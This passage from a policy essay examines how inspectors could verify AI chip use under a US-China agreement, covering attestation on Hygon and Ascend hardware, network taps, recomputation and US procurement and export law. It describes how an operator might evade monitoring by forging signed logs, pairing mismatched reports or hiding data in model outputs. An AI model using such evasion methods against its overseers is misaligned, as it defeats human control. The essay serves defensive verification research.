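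Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. One of the two systems they propose combines the confidential computing features that leading AI chips already have with data centre inspections and continuous monitoring. They expect remote attestation to be robust as long as nobody has compromised the root of trust. A customer who trusts Nvidia can reasonably accept that condition, but it is in dispute when an American inspects a Chinese chip. They also acknowledge that even a state that destroyed dozens of chips to examine them couldn't be certain that the others had no backdoor.

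Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They think that security features in AI chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but that existing features probably have flaws that can only be fixed by replacing the hardware. If the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer, she also has to check that the design contains no backdoor, in addition to checking that the chip matches the design, and she needs a way to remove the designer's usual power to approve firmware.

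The designer could also lie about the chip's speed, which would invalidate a calculation that seemed to need little trust. In the earlier example of 10,000 Ascend chips, the inspector used the speed of each chip to calculate a ceiling of about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If Huawei had reported half the true speed, the true ceiling would be about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, and the run could have exceeded the limit of $10^{25}$. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check, and examining the circuits of sample chips for a precise one.

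Other proposals rely less on what a chip reports. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as counting chips and installing cameras, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if the treaty's technical body decides that current methods can't show what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Inspectors don't need to trust a chip's signing key to confirm that it has no power. But the chips also can't do permitted work while they are off, which China might not accept for a whole generation of Ascend chips.

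These studies broadly agree that nobody should rely on assurances from the inspected state's vendor, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and on his own with Thiergart. Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for their comments. The studies also base their arguments on what a hostile state could do, and include no tests of Hygon's or Huawei's chips. Their caution is well founded because it follows from who controls the keys, but it is not evidence that either company would cheat.

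### Do signed records still help?

Attestations are arguably worth collecting even from a vendor that might lie, because each one commits the operator to a dated account. A year of reports, logs and inventories has to be consistent, both internally and with the power supply, the staff's accounts and whatever foreign intelligence agencies learn. Harack and colleagues argue that overlapping claims about chips, groups of chips and whole data centres make cheating much harder. They expect intelligence to play a supporting role, since a state can compare the declarations with what it already knows.

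Suppose an operator claims that 10,000 chips ran a chatbot throughout April, when they actually trained a banned model. Every day the operator sends the inspector a hash of the chatbot's log. In June the inspector picks some entries at random and demands the originals, which must match the hashes she already has.

If the verifier's only other evidence is reports from the same vendor, the operator can use one program to generate fake conversations, write the logs and produce matching attestations. The records will be consistent because they all came from the same program, so checking more of them will not help the verifier.

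If the verifier can re-run chosen entries from the records on a computer she trusts, in a facility that also protects the operator's secrets, the operator can no longer make up the recorded answers. She loads the declared model, enters the recorded prompts and checks that she gets the same answers. To produce those answers, the operator has to run the declared model, which takes up chip time. If the declared conversations needed 60 per cent of the chips' time, he would have at most 40 per cent left for the banned model, unless he also had undeclared chips. The records would make the violation smaller or more expensive, but would not prevent it.

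A few checks may be enough to deter a cheat. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if he expects to remain hidden. He gives up when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, a 10 per cent chance of detection is about enough. Even if only one entry in 1,000 were false, the inspector would have that chance of finding one by re-running about 106 randomly chosen entries.

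Even if the vendor is entirely complicit and will sign anything, its records are useful because the inspector can compare them with evidence that the vendor doesn't control. Suppose the inspector initially puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, and other evidence, such as power readings and intelligence, would expose a cheat 40 per cent of the time without any records to compare it with. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing wrong would lower the inspector's estimate to about 6.3 per cent. If detailed records raised the chance of exposing a cheat to 70 per cent, finding nothing wrong would lower the estimate to about 3.2 per cent.

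Most of that benefit comes from the hashes and the dates on which she received them. A hash commits the operator to a record no matter who computed the hash. Hygon's signature also shows that the record was signed with a Hygon key, which would make it harder for China to disown a false report later.

If the inspector proves that a signed report was false, Chinese officials can still claim that a rogue operator extracted the chip's key, and the attacks on AMD's processors make that believable. They could also blame an honest error. Cankaya warns that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the verification software. He recommends that the two sides test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate. Harack and colleagues note that a government that uses intelligence to contradict a report may reveal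 how it got the information, so it may choose to stay silent.

### If China had to rely on Nvidia, Intel or AMD

The same conclusions apply to a Chinese inspector in an American data centre. An American root of trust would be a good way to protect American weights from her. It would also help the US government catch an American company that broke the rules, unless the company designs its own accelerators, as Google does. The inspector should not send an Nvidia enclave secret questions she wants to reuse, or accept Nvidia's signature as proof that the US government had kept its promises.

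American companies do have more room to refuse. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would accept only software signed by Apple, so this was close to the order an inspector fears. Apple publicly refused and fought the order. The FBI dropped its request the following month after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to sign.

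China could raise similar concerns about the US government's influence over vendors. Some American surveillance orders bar the companies that receive them from telling the public. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 countries. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. It described the stake as passive, but a Chinese inspector would notice it, just as an American inspector notices Chengdu's shares in Hygon.

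These differences might lead the Chinese inspector to estimate a one-in-five chance that an American vendor would help its government cheat, instead of one in two. With the other numbers unchanged, a clean report would lower her suspicion from 10 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent in the Chinese case. Her suspicion would still be well above what it would be if she knew the vendor was honest.

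The United States could put more faith in a clean report from Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres, because Beijing can't order Nvidia to sign one. But China would worry that Washington, if it could direct Nvidia, might obtain a false report that a Chinese operator was running a banned program, which China couldn't easily disprove. CSIS expects distrust of American chips with built-in enforcement to create openings for companies in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, which buyers may regard as more neutral. Until such a company makes AI chips that both governments will accept, one of them will have a reason to doubt any report signed by only one vendor.

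## What would a second, independent root of trust add?

Governments that can't agree on one vendor could ask for evidence from two. Devices from different makers could sign the same claim. A US or jointly built device could record what enters and leaves a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, or a separate computer could repeat some of the work and compare the results. Each approach makes it harder for one company to lie, but a second device may also be able to read the secrets that the first one protects.

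### Two signatures on a Hygon server

The commercial service on Hygon processors that combines CSV reports with TPM reports is a working example. According to its developers' account for CNCF in October 2025, it works as follows:

1. When a server joins the service, its physical TPM generates an attestation key and keeps the private half. An outside certificate authority, the Privacy CA, signs a certificate for the public half.
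2. Each new confidential virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for that guest. It asks for a certificate for its own key, and the physical TPM and the Privacy CA issue one together.
3. The virtual TPM measures the guest's software as it starts, and signs a report.
4. The verifier checks the chain from the Privacy CA to the physical TPM's key, the virtual TPM's key and the report. She checks the CSV report through Hygon's own chain.

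The service packs both kinds of evidence into one combined report. But CNCF doesn't describe a field in either report that identifies the other, and two genuine reports may concern different guests. An operator could pair a CSV report from an honest guest with a TPM report from a different server. Putting the inspector's nonce in both reports wouldn't prevent this, because the operator could forward the nonce to both machines.

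A firmer link would have each report refer to the other. The guest could hash the inspector's nonce $N$ with the virtual TPM's public key $Q_v$ and put the result in the CSV report's field for the requester's data. The virtual TPM would then sign a hash of the finished CSV report along with its measurements:

$$\text{CSV report contains } H(N \,\|\, Q_v), \qquad \text{TPM report contains } H(\text{CSV report}).$$

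If the operator swapped either report, one of the hashes would no longer match. The inspector would still need the launch digest to confirm that the guest was running approved software, because that software determines which public key is hashed.

The Privacy CA takes over part of Hygon's role, since it decides which TPM keys are accepted. The developers suggest that a company could run this authority itself or leave it to an industry body. Two governments could also run it jointly, and then Hygon could not get a fictitious server accepted just by issuing a certificate for it. But the authority would normally rely on the TPM's manufacturer to vouch for each chip, and if that manufacturer is Chinese, both roots are subject to the same government.

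Hygon also controls the CSV report and memory protection. The developers describe how AMD and Intel processors isolate the virtual TPM, but not how Hygon processors do. If the virtual TPM runs in memory that Hygon protects, dishonest Hygon firmware could read the virtual TPM's private key and forge the second report as well. The inspector's two signatures on claims about the guest might then both depend on Hygon. The physical TPM is more independent, but it mainly provides evidence about how the host started.

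### What two roots do to the odds

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Hygon's root would fail her and a 10 per cent chance that a second device would. To keep the example simple, a root that fails will both sign false claims and leak secrets. If the failures are independent and she accepts only claims that both devices sign, a false claim passes with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05.$$

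A secret that both devices can read stays safe only if neither fails, so it leaks with probability

$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.9) = 0.55.$$

Adding the second device cuts the chance of a successful lie by a factor of ten, because a liar would have to defeat both devices. It also slightly raises the chance of a leak, because a thief needs to defeat only one. If the inspector initially sees a 10 per cent chance of cheating, as in the earlier example, a clean report from Hygon alone lowers it to about 5.3 per cent, and clean reports from both devices lower it to about 0.6 per cent.

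These results depend on independence:

| Evidence the inspector requires | False claim passes | Secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon alone | 50% | 50% |
| Hygon and the second device, failing independently | 5% | 55% |
| The same pair, if the second device fails only when Hygon does | 10% | 50% |
| Hygon and another Chinese device that obeys the same orders | 50% | 50% |

Even a small overlap between the devices raises the risk considerably. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that breaks both at once, such as a bug in a shared cryptographic library, the chance of a successful lie rises from 5 to about 9.8 per cent. Adding a third device with its own 10 per cent chance of failure would lower this only to about 5.5 per cent if it used the same library. Cankaya also warns of this problem in his 2026 working paper, and recommends that checking devices come from separate suppliers and share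 little code or architecture. If the devices are in the same building, an operator who can tamper with one may also be able to tamper with the other.

China would put different numbers in the table. It might think an American device more likely than Hygon to leak model weights, and refuse to let the American device read them. It could also object that requiring a second signature would let the American device block honest reports by withholding its signature. Even without sabotage, if each device is out of order 1 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of honest reports will lack at least one signature.

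### A device on the network link

The risk of leaks is much smaller if the second device can read secrets but has no way to send them out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, and if the inspector later picks a hash, the operator must produce the matching data for a confidential check.

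China would worry that an American device might hide stolen information among the hashes. An optical splitter, which is little more than glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends. He computes the hashes himself and compares them with that copy. Since the device could also signal through tiny variations in timing or light, the operator's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on in a fresh signal. A second splitter lets the inspector's device confirm that the operator hasn't changed them.

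The inspector, conversely, worries that the operator might hide the results of a banned job in ordinary traffic. Network packets contain numbers that software can choose freely, such as a connection's starting sequence number, and these could carry a message. The device therefore overwrites them with random numbers, but whoever supplied those could hide a message too. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin flip. Each side picks a random string and commits to it, for example by sending its hash. After both have committed, they reveal their strings and combine them with XOR. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's string. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

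With this arrangement, neither side needs to trust a processor that the other supplied. It would complement an attestation from a Chinese enclave well, because even if Hygon's report falsely lists a server as running an approved chatbot, the operator still has to show that the chatbot would have produced the answers whose hashes the device has already sent.

Some information could still get out. Chatbots choose words partly at random, and when the inspector repeats a calculation, small rounding differences leave some doubt about which word the model should have chosen. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use that doubt to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is a word or part of a word. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes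 that every chip runs at full speed and the operator controls all the output. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* turns the same idea into a measurement. The inspector checks how well an approved computation predicts each token that left the data centre. If it predicts a token with certainty, that token can't carry a hidden message.

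The device makes the results of a banned job hard to take out, but only if every other route is closed, including radio and power lines. It does not stop the job from running or limit hidden messages going in. A software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet built the hardware and tested it against attacks.

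Monitoring traffic between the chips would reveal more about training but would be much harder. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price up front, whereas those inside would probably have to be phased in and record only random samples. Baker and colleagues add that capturing all traffic between chips would mean redesigning the hardware that carries it, some of which shares a package with the chips. The inspector would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic, such as that between Ascend chips under Huawei's Unisec system.

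### Repeating the work on another computer

The inspector can test the records behind the hashes by repeating some of the work, as in the earlier example of the chatbot logs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 random records gives a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one in a thousand. The sample size is the same for a million records or a trillion, so a small computer could check a large data centre.

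She would want to use a computer that Huawei did not make, but different chips can give slightly different answers. For example, if a machine that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and a tiny difference can change which word a model chooses next.

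To fix this, Cankaya proposes that the operator record what determines the order of addition: the chip model, exact weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a finished model answers requests. With this record, a different computer can add the numbers in the original order. Cankaya says he has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

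Alternatively, the inspector could repeat the work on Ascend chips in her own custody. In the working paper *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya concedes that using the operator's own technology to catch his lies "seems fallible". A chip with a backdoor could return whatever answer the operator had claimed. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes that a small computer trusted by the inspector send the chip the inputs but not the claimed answer. The chip then could not copy the answer, but if the same backdoor altered the calculation on both the operator's chip and the inspector's, both would give the same wrong answer.

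Baker and colleagues also suggest having the operator convert their program to run on the inspector's hardware. The results might match only approximately, but a backdoor that changed them more than slightly would still be noticed. Emulating an entire AI chip in software would be a stricter check, but an expert they interviewed estimated the computational overhead at around 10,000 times.

*Verde* (2025) describes how a referee can resolve a disagreement between two computers' results without repeating the whole job. The computers hash their intermediate results, and the referee finds the first training or inference step where the hashes differ, then the first operation within that step. It recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. A third country could run a referee of that size. The method works only if computers that do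 the job correctly get exactly the same bits on different hardware.

Readers of Cankaya's working paper questioned whether exact repetition is realistic. One argued that it would require freezing an entire stack of software, much of it closed, and that the cost would drive work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that finished models usually give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but still thought training would be much harder to repeat. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and relying on audits after training until better methods are ready. So the technique is least mature for checking what worries the inspector most, whether the state ran a banned training job.

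Repeating the work also exposes the operator's weights and data to another computer. Scher and Thiergart consider a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country, but warn that any company in the chip supply chain could have planted a vulnerability and that building confidence could take years. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector supply and run the computers, while the operator's side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

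Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the leak. They let an operator prove that a known calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it, so the inspector's computer never handles the weights. The obstacle is the amount of computation they need. In the best example Cankaya cites, proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, or about 108 proofs per chip per day. He calculates that 100 such chips could check a fleet of 200,000. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much work per proof. An exact check would also have to reproduce the original chip's rounding inside the proof, which is an unsolved problem.

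### What the 2026 draft asks of each side

Cankaya's working paper combines network devices and recomputation in one system. The system does not require the verifier to trust a Hygon or Ascend chip, and it does not need the chip's attestation or signing key. The operator has to send all traffic through monitored links, keep the hashed data, and record how each job ran.

| Part of the system | Who relies on it | What it has to do |
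|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the data centre | Neither side | Do work that the operator can later account for |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both sides | Copy a signal, or let it through in one direction |
| Network devices | The inspector | Hash traffic using fixed circuits, without software |
| Small checking computers | One party each | Compare results and control what leaves |
| Fast computers for repeating work | Neither side | Calculate an answer without knowing the claimed one |

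The checks take place in a sealed area inside the operator's data centre. It holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and nothing leaves until their answers agree. As with two roots of trust, using three sets makes a false verdict less likely but creates more places where secrets could leak, so the design depends on the seal. The area could be as small as three server racks, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

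Checking whether computers agree can leak information. A dishonest computer could give a wrong answer on purpose, and the resulting disagreement would reveal one bit to someone outside. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such disagreements they will tolerate before investigating.

An optional addition tests a server's memory. An outside device fills the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If every response is correct and on time, the server has no room left for a hidden model. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use this timing difference to tell one server's memory from another's.

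He calls his account of possible attackers "under-developed", and asks how much of a data centre's routine traffic, such as remote logins and file transfers, an operator could explain. He also leaves open where the inspector's end of the line should be, how to power the devices safely, and how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile state couldn't suppress. The design doesn't cover undeclared data centres. One reader pointed out that AI programs looking for forbidden uses would raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among them.

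Cankaya wrote the working paper and the research notes and is the first author of the network device paper, so agreement among these sources is not independent support.

### Building and choosing the devices

An American company could build the network device, provided China could check its output. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, open design that both sides have vetted and perhaps developed together. The inspected state would watch the devices being made, scan them and take some apart to look for spying equipment. The inspector would want a supply chain she trusted and tamper-evident cases. Each side could also supply the processors it relies on, so that only the splitters and one-way links would have to satisfy both sides. These parts contain no computing logic, and a microscope is enough to inspect the simplest splitters.

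As with the chips, the laboratory would have to destroy a random sample, because nobody should reinstall a device that the other side has taken apart. A sample can easily miss a single altered device, which may be all a spy needs. If one device in 200 contains a hidden transmitter and the laboratory destroys 30, it has only a 15 per cent chance of finding the transmitter.

Choosing between pairs works better. The factory delivers two devices for each position, and the coin-flip method decides which one to install and which to send to the laboratory. If the maker alters one device in a pair, it has a 50 per cent chance of going to the laboratory. If he alters one device in each of ten pairs, the chance that none of the ten goes to the laboratory is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. The draw must happen after delivery so that the maker can't know which devices will be examined.

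This doubles the number of devices, which is affordable at the boundary. Cankaya estimates that the devices for a $10 billion data centre would cost less than $1 million, and a spare set would cost the same again. Destroying half the Ascend chips would be far too expensive. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can recognise an altered device, which is reasonable for a splitter but much less so for a processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Random selection should therefore supplement the checks on a device's output rather than replace them.

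### Guarding them

A device that passes the draw is still vulnerable on its way to the rack. Both sides could seal it at the factory and watch it until installation. After that, Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the cables, the building's perimeter, and everyone who enters. The cables matter as much as the device because an operator could secretly run a second fibre out of the building instead of attacking the first.

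The guards also need to be watched. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI. Cankaya adds that the inspected state could insist that the inspectors on each team come from varied backgrounds and monitor one another, which would make it harder to recruit a whole team as spies.

Harack and colleagues think that purpose-built verification hardware and a mutually verified data centre could be ready within a few years, given a serious effort. The two need not be ready at the same time. Network devices could start collecting hashes before the governments agree on where to repeat the work, and the inspector could check the hashes months later, as long as the operator had kept the data and the record of how each job ran.

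## Would US law let an inspector use Chinese-rooted hardware?

An inspectorate that wanted a Hygon server to attack, or Ascend chips on which to repeat a calculation, would have to satisfy American law as well as China. No US statute deals with Chinese roots of trust as such. Congress and the Commerce Department wrote the relevant rules to keep Chinese parts out of government systems and American technology out of certain Chinese companies. How far they restrict an inspector depends on what she does with the hardware:

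| Act | US rules that could reach it |
|---|---|
| Buying a Chinese device for a US agency | Section 889; Section 5949 from December 2027; General Prohibition 10 |
| Running one on a US network | Cryptographic validation; Section 5949 for critical systems; technology supply-chain rules |
| Sending US technology to the vendor | The Entity List |
| Reading a report signed by a machine in China | Possibly General Prohibition 10, if the machine uses Ascend chips |

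### Buying a Chinese device

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying equipment that relies on certain Chinese telecommunications products. This ban took effect on 13 August 2019, according to *Section 889 Policies*, a page on the government's Acquisition.gov site. A second ban took effect a year later and bars contracts with any company that relies on such products. A contractor that supplied inspectors could therefore lose the work because of Huawei equipment in its Beijing office.

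The law, as reproduced in Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and security-related equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The Secretary of Defense can add telecommunications or surveillance equipment from other companies that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.

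The section doesn't define telecommunications equipment. A Kunpeng server used only for calculation may fall outside the term, though a cautious lawyer would probably treat any Huawei server as covered. The section doesn't name Hygon, but a Hygon server with a Huawei network card could still break the rule. The section exempts equipment that can neither route nor read users' data, but most network cards would not qualify. The ban also applies to federal grants and loans, so an agency could not avoid it by paying a university to buy the equipment.

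Section 5949 of the 2023 act is broader because it covers chips of every kind. From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from SMIC, the memory maker CXMT or the flash memory maker YMTC. The council that writes federal purchasing rules published a draft regulation, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), in the Federal Register in February and took comments until 20 April. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense can extend the ban to other chipmakers with ties to the Chinese government by publishing a decision.

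Whether this law's ban applies depends on who designed, made or supplied the chips, not on who holds the signing keys. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's suppliers, the ban will cover the Ascend 950. A Hygon server is harder to classify. Even if a foreign foundry made the processor, the memory modules might come from CXMT or the solid-state drive from YMTC, and either would bring the server under the ban.

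Under the draft regulation, a seller must make a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips came from but doesn't need an outside audit. The seller may rely in good faith on a certificate from its own supplier. The inspectorate could therefore end up relying on Hygon's claim about the foundry before it had tested any of Hygon's other claims.

The draft has no exemption for small purchases, so it covers even the purchase of one sample chip. The statute also forbids agencies to "obtain" covered products, which may rule out borrowing servers from China free of charge. However, an agency may keep equipment it acquired before the start date and buy spare parts for it. The draft also gives agencies until 23 December 2028 to buy commercial products that have no alternative. An inspectorate could reasonably argue that a Hygon server has no alternative if the purpose is to test Hygon servers.

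### Using an Ascend chip

A separate obstacle already applies to Huawei's accelerators. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone from buying, using, storing, transporting or servicing an item subject to US export rules if they know it is connected with a violation of those rules.

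BIS presumes that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D fall under this prohibition. It reasons that Chinese companies probably designed such chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology, without the necessary licences. The guidance also covers other advanced AI chips designed by Chinese companies, wherever they were made. A buyer can ask the supplier for proof that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design to the foundry and the return of the finished chips, but Huawei is unlikely to have it.

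BIS says it will not take action against anyone who obtains one of these chips "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation", giving destructive testing as an example. This suits a laboratory that strips chips and photographs their layers much better than an inspector who keeps a rack of Ascend chips to repeat an operator's calculations. She would be using the chips as computers, and analysing the operator's records rather than the chips themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, BIS's usual licence exceptions for advanced chips do not apply either, so she would need a separate waiver.

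A rule in force since 19 November 2026 could affect recomputation on American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to or for Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so a checking centre with 100 of them would have about 1.6 million points, well below the threshold even if BIS decided that the centre was working "for" the Chinese operator. Shipping the chips to a site in China would still need a licence.

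### Running a Chinese device on a US network

Once the inspectorate owns a Chinese server, federal rules on cryptography limit what it can store there. An agency that uses cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use products validated under the FIPS 140 standard. NIST, which runs the validation programme with its Canadian counterpart, treats information encrypted with an unvalidated product as unencrypted.

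SM2, SM3 and SM4 are not among NIST's approved algorithms. A CSV guest whose memory is encrypted only with SM4 would therefore count as unprotected, however strong SM4 is. Hygon could submit a product that also offers AES, but validation would not make SM4 an approved algorithm. NIST scheduled the last certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the validation standard, to move to its historical list in September 2026. A 2002 law removed agencies' power to waive these standards, although the President can modify a standard in the public interest. The National Security Agency sets separate rules for classified systems and doesn't approve the SM algorithms either.

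The simplest answer for a test laboratory is to keep real government information off the Chinese machines. Staff could load invented data into a CSV guest, try to steal it, and write up the results on an ordinary validated computer.

The two networks should also be separate because Section 5949 has a stricter provision for critical systems, mainly those used for national security. This provision covers products that use other products containing the banned chips. The draft's example is a ground station that controls a drone with a banned chip inside. A classified workstation that controlled a Chinese test server might also be covered, even if every chip in the workstation were American.

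Executive Order 13873, signed on 15 May 2019, also lets the Commerce Department ban or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, including China. The department used this power in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

The order doesn't itself prohibit a Hygon server. The department would first have to rule on a particular transaction or write a rule for a class of products. It can allow a transaction on conditions such as isolation from other networks, and the order sets no standard period for that permission. In Kaspersky's case, the department did not penalise people who kept using software they already had, and it exempted the company's threat reports and training because they were purely informational.

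### Sending technology to Hygon or Huawei

The inspector might want Hygon to change its chips, for example by adding a firmware hash to their attestation reports. If American engineers designed the change, they would have to consider the Entity List's restrictions before sending Hygon the design.

The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019). It added Sugon, Hygon and the two ventures with AMD on 24 June. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) requires a licence to send Sugon or the Hygon companies anything subject to US export rules. It sets a presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will refuse licence applications, and it allows no licence exceptions.

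The Entity List allows some business with the companies on it. Squire Patton Boggs' *US-EU Export Controls and Sanctions Alert* (2019) notes that suppliers may still accept payment for goods they have already delivered, and the restrictions concern items that go to a listed company rather than items that come from one. The list therefore allows the inspectorate to buy a Hygon server, but the inspectorate would need a licence to return it to Hygon for repair, because everything in the United States is subject to the export rules, including foreign equipment that is there temporarily. The same restriction covers replacement parts and some technical support.

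In 2019, companies could still supply Hygon with many foreign-made goods if controlled American content made up no more than 25 per cent of their value. Commerce restricted these sales in October 2022 by adding "footnote 4" to the entries for Hygon and Sugon. The footnote extends the licence requirement to certain products made abroad, according to a 2025 rule reproduced by FR Tracker. The requirement can apply to a chip with no American parts if a foundry made it with American technology. The 2025 rule also listed Nettrix and Suma, two companies that had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon.

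If the footnote required a foundry to get a licence to make Hygon's processor and the foundry didn't get one, General Prohibition 10 could also apply to the processor, which would create a risk for buyers. BIS has published no presumption against Hygon's ordinary server processors, and a buyer who knows of no violation has a much better defence than someone who buys an Ascend 910C. Even so, the inspectorate should get a written answer from BIS before ordering. Hygon's DCU accelerators are riskier, because some may be fast enough to count as advanced AI chips under the 2025 guidance.

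The pending Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds stakes together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent by two listed companies would be enough. If it takes effect, an unlisted software subsidiary of Hygon could need the same licence as its parent. BIS published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

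The inspectorate could avoid much of the export restriction by publishing its designs. US export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely, and since 2022 they have also let American companies share some less sensitive technology with companies on the US Entity List while working on international standards. An open specification for a better attestation report could reach Hygon by either route, but secret test methods and unpublished flaws could not.

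### Reading a signed report

Sections 889 and 5949 hardly apply to reading an attestation from a machine that China owns, because the inspector buys nothing. The attestation might cross Huawei routers leaving China, but Section 889 has an exception for services that connect to a third party's network. Sending a nonce to Hygon's secure processor transfers no technology. Sending a test program to run inside the guest is an export, and the inspector would need a licence to send an unpublished program to a listed operator such as Sugon.

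The FIPS rules should not stop her from checking an SM2 signature either. She is using SM2 only to find out whether a foreign machine signed a message, not to protect American information. The agency can then protect its stored copy of the message with an approved algorithm. If an official reviewer read the rules more strictly for software that a federal agency runs, a non-government laboratory could check the signature and report the result.

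US law is somewhat unclear on Ascend chips because General Prohibition 10 forbids their "use" and makes no exception for inspections. An inspector is only reading a document if the operator requests the report and hands it over. But if she sends the nonce herself, the chip computes a signature at her request, and a strict lawyer might call that use. BIS seems unlikely to prosecute a US official for inspecting Chinese chips under an agreement her government had signed. Private contractors would want firmer assurance, which BIS could give by adding one sentence to its guidance.

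### Who can waive the rules?

| Rule | Who can give permission | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | The head of an agency, once for each company that asks | No more than two years after each part took effect, so until August 2021 or August 2022 |
| Section 889 | The Director of National Intelligence | No limit in the section |
| Section 5949 | The head of the agency that is buying | Up to two years, renewable |
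| Section 5949 | The Director of National Intelligence, or the Secretary of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy, for any agency | No limit in the draft |
| Entity List | BIS, by licence | As the licence states |
| General Prohibition 10 | BIS, by separate authorisation | As the authorisation states |
| Supply-chain order | The Commerce Department | As its decision states |
| FIPS 140 | No agency; the President can modify the standard | Until someone changes it again |

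To waive the Section 5949 ban, an agency head must find, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce, that no permitted product is available when needed at a reasonable price. The agency head must also conclude, after consulting the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, that the waiver is unlikely to harm critical national security interests. Officials who can waive the ban for any agency must find that the waiver serves those interests. The draft defines critical national security interests to include foreign relations, which gives an arms control inspectorate a good argument for a waiver. It also describes waivers as a bridge to compliance and "not an indefinite reprieve", so a laboratory meant to last ten years should not count on repeated renewals.

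Removing Hygon from the Entity List would be harder than getting one licence. The committee that runs the list includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. It adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so any one department could block Hygon's removal.

### Could a treaty override them?

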